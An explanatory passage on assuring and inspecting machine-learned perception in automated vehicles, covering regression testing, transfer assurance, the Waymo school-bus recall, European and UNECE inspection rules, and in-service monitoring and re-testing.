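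Engineers use regression testing to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. For the shuttle, the manufacturer would run the old and new detectors on the same encounters and compare them case by case. Suppose the old detector missed 20 people in a release test of 200,000 encounters and the new one misses 18. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the new detector may have found 12 of the original 20 and missed 10 people whom the old one detected. Reviewers should look at those 10 in case the new version does worse with one group, as the retrained detector did with wheelchair users at dusk in the earlier example.

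The test should also include every kind of miss the operator has found in service, using clips the engineers kept out of training. Because the test covers only recorded situations, the operator should still release the new weights to a few shuttles first.

Repeating all the safety work for each new version is expensive. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* proposes a way to repeat only part of it. The paper is by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, where AMLAS was developed. Its title refers to transfer learning, in which engineers keep large parts of a network fixed and retrain only some of its layers.

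The process has three stages. First, engineers build the safety case and derive monitors from its assumptions. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. Second, when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants a change, people assess which parts of the safety case are affected. They may find a new operating restriction is enough. If they choose retraining, they plan it to keep as much of the safety case valid as possible. Third, they retrain the network, repeat the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

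For the shuttle, retraining for canopy riders would not change the requirements, the camera or the description of the routes, so the manufacturer could keep its evidence about them. It could also keep any tests of the fixed layers, since those layers would still compute the same values from the same image. But the detector's final output also depends on the retrained layers, so the manufacturer would have to measure the miss rate again for every kind of road user. Retraining could also fail if too many layers are kept fixed, because the later layers cannot learn to tell a canopy rider from a parked cart if the fixed layers' output does not distinguish them. Picardi and colleagues present transfer assurance as a concept with open challenges, so how much work it would save in practice is unknown.

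### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had long included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and needing to move on. Comparing versions case by case is meant to find this kind of regression. The regression also involved a conflict between two of Waymo's release criteria, one on obeying traffic rules and another on delays to other vehicles.

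The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, the Safety Board decided to issue a recall. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

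The update fixed one cause, but cars kept passing school buses illegally. CBT News' *waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in texas* says the Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete. Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo later adopted this kind of temporary restriction for floods and construction zones.

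*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes a case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The Waymo car did nothing unusual by a no-worse-than-human criterion, but it failed the scenario-based criterion that the law sets for every driver.

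In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The problem recurred, but the update may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. If, for example, there had been 40 incidents in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 60 in the next 36 school weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds.

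Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, because the case on 22 September did not lead to one. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass, counting mistakes by remote assistants as well as by the software. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 1 in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to encounter 2,995 stopped buses without a violation.

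## What current rules require

A Waymo car with the faulty school-bus software could have passed a garage inspection, because nothing on it was worn or broken. The law handles worn or broken parts separately from faulty software. Under roadworthiness rules, an inspector examines each vehicle at intervals and passes or fails it. In-service monitoring rules apply to the vehicle type, meaning all vehicles built to the same design. They require the manufacturer to collect data on how the type performs and report certain events to an authority.

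The table shows how far each kind of rule covers the four things an inspector can examine on a shuttle.

| | Roadworthiness inspection | In-service monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Covered, one vehicle at a time | Covered if a fault leads to a reportable event |
| Computing hardware | Dead parts and recorded faults, but rarely silent errors | Covered if a fault leads to a reportable event |
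| Stored weights | The software version at most | Covered through the manufacturer's control of updates |
| Fit between the weights and the street | Not covered | Covered if misses lead to reportable events |

### The European inspection deal

The Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026) announced a provisional agreement on vehicle inspections, which negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments reached on 2 December 2026. Inspectors would have to check driver assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, according to The Brussels Times. Infobae's *Adiós a las fronteras para la ITV* (2026) reports that roadside checks will include these systems too.

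Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the agreement formally. Member states then have three years to write it into national law, so some countries may not start the new checks until 2030.

Cars and vans more than four years old will still need a test only every two years, although countries may test more often. The European Commission had proposed annual tests for those over ten years old. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back cross-border roadworthiness car certificates* reports that Parliament's transport committee rejected this in the spring because it considered the change disproportionate and saw too little evidence that annual tests would reduce accidents. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer transport, disagrees, and its *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026) describes the agreement as the bare minimum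 for road safety.

A two-year interval may suit parts that wear slowly, but it does little to catch a camera that a garage misaligns the day after a test. A shuttle would drive 80,000 miles before its next test. Authorities will be able to require an additional check after a major accident, and HuffPost Greece's *ΕΕ* reports that a test will be compulsory after modifications that significantly affect safety. Replacing a windscreen can move the camera behind it, but would probably not qualify under either rule.

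For learned components, checking for recalls could be more useful than inspecting vehicles more often. A software fault is usually fixed with a new version, and an inspector could fail any vehicle that still had the old one. The transport committee wanted vehicles with an outstanding mandatory recall to fail inspection, but according to HuffPost Greece, the December agreement makes checking recall repairs optional.

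### A proposal for automated vehicles

A separate proposal, submitted in May 2026 to a working group of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), concerns inspections of self-driving vehicles. UNECE hosts the forum where most car-making countries agree on vehicle rules.

*Provisions for periodical technical inspections of automated/autonomous vehicles* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations, summarises the proposal. Inspectors would check the condition and operation of the vehicle and its automated driving system. They would read its status and fault information through a standard connection and run functional tests with set limits. A qualified person would have to be able to do all this with standard equipment and without taking anything apart.

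These conditions fit the workshop tests of cameras and radars described earlier. They could also let an inspector check which software is installed. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, provides for software identification numbers that an inspector can read electronically. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on software identification in September (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). But a number the shuttle reports is weaker evidence than a hash calculated on a separate computer. To calculate the hash, the inspector would need access to the file itself, and manufacturers may resist giving it.

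The proposal would not make an inspector count misses on the street, so a shuttle that regularly misses canopy riders could still pass.

### Who walks around a driverless vehicle

Drivers do a good deal of inspection without equipment. They look at the tyres before setting off, and during the day they may notice a strange noise or a soft brake pedal. Somebody else has to do this work for a driverless vehicle.

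Germany makes the vehicle's keeper, which for the shuttles would be the operator, responsible for regular inspections. Its ordinance on the approval and operation of autonomous vehicles (AFGBV) requires an extended check each day before operation, covering the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, and safety-related electronics and sensors. Every 90 days, the keeper must also have the whole vehicle inspected according to the manufacturer's operating manual. A shuttle would drive about 110 miles between daily checks and about 10,000 miles between full inspections, compared with 80,000 miles under the European two-year cycle.

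The daily check takes significant labor. If it took ten minutes per shuttle, a fleet of 1,000 would need about 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 technicians on eight-hour shifts.

In the United States, a truck driver must be satisfied that the vehicle is safe before driving it, and officers can stop it for a roadside inspection. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American enforcement agencies, has developed a different procedure for driverless trucks. Specially trained staff, who may work for the trucking company, inspect the truck and must have any defects repaired before it leaves. The truck then sends roadside officers an electronic message that it has passed inspection, so they normally don't need to stop it.

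FleetOwner's *PrePass integrates autonomous truck inspections with roadside screening systems* (2026) reports that Kodiak AI, which makes driverless trucks, and PrePass, whose service lets approved trucks bypass weigh stations, are linking autonomous truck inspections to roadside screening. They are starting in Texas and Louisiana, and Kodiak planned to begin driverless commercial operations by the end of 2026. A depot inspection can be more thorough than a roadside one, but the operator's own staff carry it out, and they are less independent than a police officer.

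Britain has not yet settled who must check a vehicle that has no driver. Drivers of lorries and buses normally do a walkaround check before the vehicle's first use each day. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to take responsibility for journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle, so they are the obvious candidates to do this check too. Their exact duties depend on regulations made under the Act, which the government planned to implement fully in the second half of 2027.

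### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. In a type approval, an authority examines a design before the manufacturer may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

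The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules would enter into force in roughly one month, which is too early for this regulation.

The global regulation depends on further decisions by each country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries are expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and to notify the forum if they cannot. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

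The new rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for managing safety from development to the end of service, and to have it audited. Manufacturers must argue in a safety case that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and must test it on tracks, on public roads and in simulations whose credibility they can demonstrate. Each vehicle needs a recorder for safety-related data. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles' performance and report on it.

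Few of these duties have pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). According to Sidley, the January draft requires, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News, but a technician cannot measure that with a gauge.

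One reason for this approach is that the rules have to work both in countries that approve vehicles in advance and in countries that do not, and a safety case can be adapted to either system. Another is that no fixed list of tests can include every situation on a street, and a manufacturer that knows the list can adjust its software to pass. With a safety case, the manufacturer must at least explain why its tests are sufficient for the places where its vehicles will drive.

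The disadvantage is that the manufacturer largely sets the pass mark. The shuttle's limit of 2 misses in 10,000 encounters would be part of the operator's and manufacturer's own argument, and two authorities could judge it differently. UNECE is preparing guidance to make these decisions more consistent. The guidance offers explanations and examples without adding obligations, and it could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

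### What a manufacturer has to report

According to Sidley, the draft requires manufacturers to have processes to monitor the system in operation, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities, and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. The May version of the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences.

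Deadlines for reports vary between legal systems. The American crash-reporting order, for example, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes and lets them report many lesser ones monthly. But for a learned component, which events must be reported can matter more than how quickly. Under the figures used to derive the detector's limit, the shuttles would hit about one person the detector missed each year at the release miss rate, and about two if that rate doubled. Even at the doubled rate, there would be a 41% chance of no more than one such collision in a year, so an authority that received every report within an hour might see nothing unusual.

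Near misses are more frequent than crashes, and the European Commission has presented research on using them. The study tested possible safety performance indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832, where guessing would score 0.5. Because the recordings came from human drivers, the indicators still need to be checked on automated vehicles.

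Definitions also affect the count. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some experts asked in May whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question, noting that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

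Work on a second phase has begun. In October, the Commission presented possible changes to the rules on safety management and monitoring, and Britain proposed considering what a vehicle must do when remote support fails to arrive. Japan asked for a review of end-to-end systems, in which one network performs the whole driving task, citing limited insight into their decisions and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Such systems could also complicate an inspection, because a network that turns images straight into steering and braking may produce no list of detected people for an inspector to check for misses. The inspector would have to judge the driving instead, which may not reveal those misses, because a shuttle may pass safely through a crossing without having detected everyone there.

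### China and the United States

China has its own binding standard, GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and trucks that can drive themselves under at least some conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types. At the UNECE meeting in January, China's representative said the national regulation was based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions.

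The standard specifies how a vehicle must stop safely when it cannot continue. A fully driverless vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on the severity of the failure, and switch on its hazard lights. This requirement limits harm only from failures that the vehicle detects, so it does not protect a rider whom the detector misses without any sign of a fault.

The United States has no comparable federal rule. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, data monitoring, fleet maintenance and continuous safety monitoring. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

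### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation links the inspection of individual vehicles to the monitoring of a whole type more closely than road transport does. Airlines inspect each aircraft on an approved schedule, while manufacturers collect reports about the type. In Europe, a manufacturer that identifies a possible unsafe condition must report it within 72 hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can then issue an airworthiness directive, which may require every operator of the type to inspect its aircraft, repair them or accept a restriction. A crack found on one airliner can therefore lead to mandatory checks for the same crack on all others of its type.

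For machine learning, EASA has developed non-binding guidance on "learning assurance", meaning evidence that engineers managed the data, training and testing well enough to trust a network on inputs it has not seen. The second issue, from 2024, covers systems that assist pilots or share tasks with them. In it, EASA assumes that training ends before approval, as it did for the shuttle's frozen detector, and asks applicants to record data in service for a continuous safety assessment. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

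Medical devices have a problem similar to that of the missed pedestrian. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But if software overlooks a tumour on a scan, the patient may become ill years later without anyone connecting the illness with the software.

The FDA has addressed this mainly through guidance. Its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends planning how to monitor performance after release, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure that performance and detect drift. Under a separate scheme, the FDA can authorise certain future changes to a device in advance, together with the tests each new version must pass. A similar scheme for the shuttles would set out beforehand how the manufacturer may retrain the detector and the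 highest miss rate allowed for each group of road users. That would speed up a repair for canopy riders, but the operator would still have to notice that the detector needed repair.

### A laboratory on the road

Monitoring after release is necessary partly because tests before release leave so much unresolved. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that European regulation has removed the boundary between testing and deployment. He examines the EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, which preceded the UN rules but, like them, relies on scenario tests and monitoring.

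Eriksson starts from three established reasons why algorithms are hard to understand: companies keep them secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read them, and some are too complex even for experts. He adds a fourth kind of opacity, which arises when behaviour emerges only as the machine interacts with an open environment. The canopy scooter fits this description, because an engineer could not learn from the detector's file or a photograph of the street that the shuttles miss these riders.

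In his analysis, regulators have responded by limiting where vehicles may operate, testing how the whole vehicle behaves instead of the mechanisms inside it, and moving much of the checking onto public roads after approval. He concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and that members of the public have become subjects in an experiment that keeps being extended.

Regulators have good reasons for this approach. Kalra and Paddock calculated that test-driving alone would take decades to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Delaying release that long could lead to more deaths if the cars turn out to be safer, as Waymo's record so far suggests. Some faults also become dangerous only after release. Testing in year one could not have measured how often the shuttles would meet a scooter that nobody had yet designed.

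Eriksson is therefore right that testing continues on the street, but that alone is a weak objection, since the alternative is to stop testing once the vehicles are in service. The conditions of that testing make his comparison with an experiment more troubling. A well-run drug trial has consenting volunteers, a committee that reviews the results, and rules on when to stop. A wheelchair user crossing at dusk has not consented, and the UN rules set no numerical performance limit at which an authority must withdraw a fleet.

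Avenoso (2026), who directs the European Transport Safety Council, makes a related complaint in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*. He argues that Europe has allowed cars that can steer, brake and overtake under a driver's supervision without a matching change in how it monitors safety. Regulators could answer much of this criticism by publishing what manufacturers report and setting limits in advance.

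### Re-testing after years of use

None of these rules requires an independent body to re-test an unchanged learned component after a set number of years. Authorities can ask for evidence or order further tests if they suspect a problem, but the shuttle's detector could reach its fifth year without anyone outside the company having counted its misses on current streets.

A change to the software usually triggers a new test. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UNECE paper on AI in vehicles, retraining creates a new version that manufacturers must validate, verify and assess again before installing it as a controlled update. This is sensible for new weights, but it also means that a manufacturer that leaves its detector unchanged has no new version to submit, even if the streets where it operates have changed.

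The audits in the UN rules come closer to an independent check, because outsiders periodically carry out some of them. But an auditor examines the company's procedures, and might approve the shuttle operator's review of clips without noticing that the log omits the people the detector missed.

The AAMVA, which represents the state and provincial agencies that license drivers and register vehicles, has asked NHTSA to add requirements for independent review of safety cases and for periodic updates to them based on operating data. Each update would require the operator to show that its assumption about the mix of road users was still true, even if it had not changed any model weights.

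European law already provides for independent re-tests of exhaust emissions. Under rules introduced after the Volkswagen scandal, approval authorities must check samples of cars in use, up to five years old or 100,000 km, and accredited outside laboratories may test them too. Some of these tests take place on ordinary roads, where software that detects laboratory tests would not help a car pass. The authorities compare the results with a numerical limit for each pollutant. A similar programme for pedestrian detectors would first need agreement on how to count misses and how many to allow.
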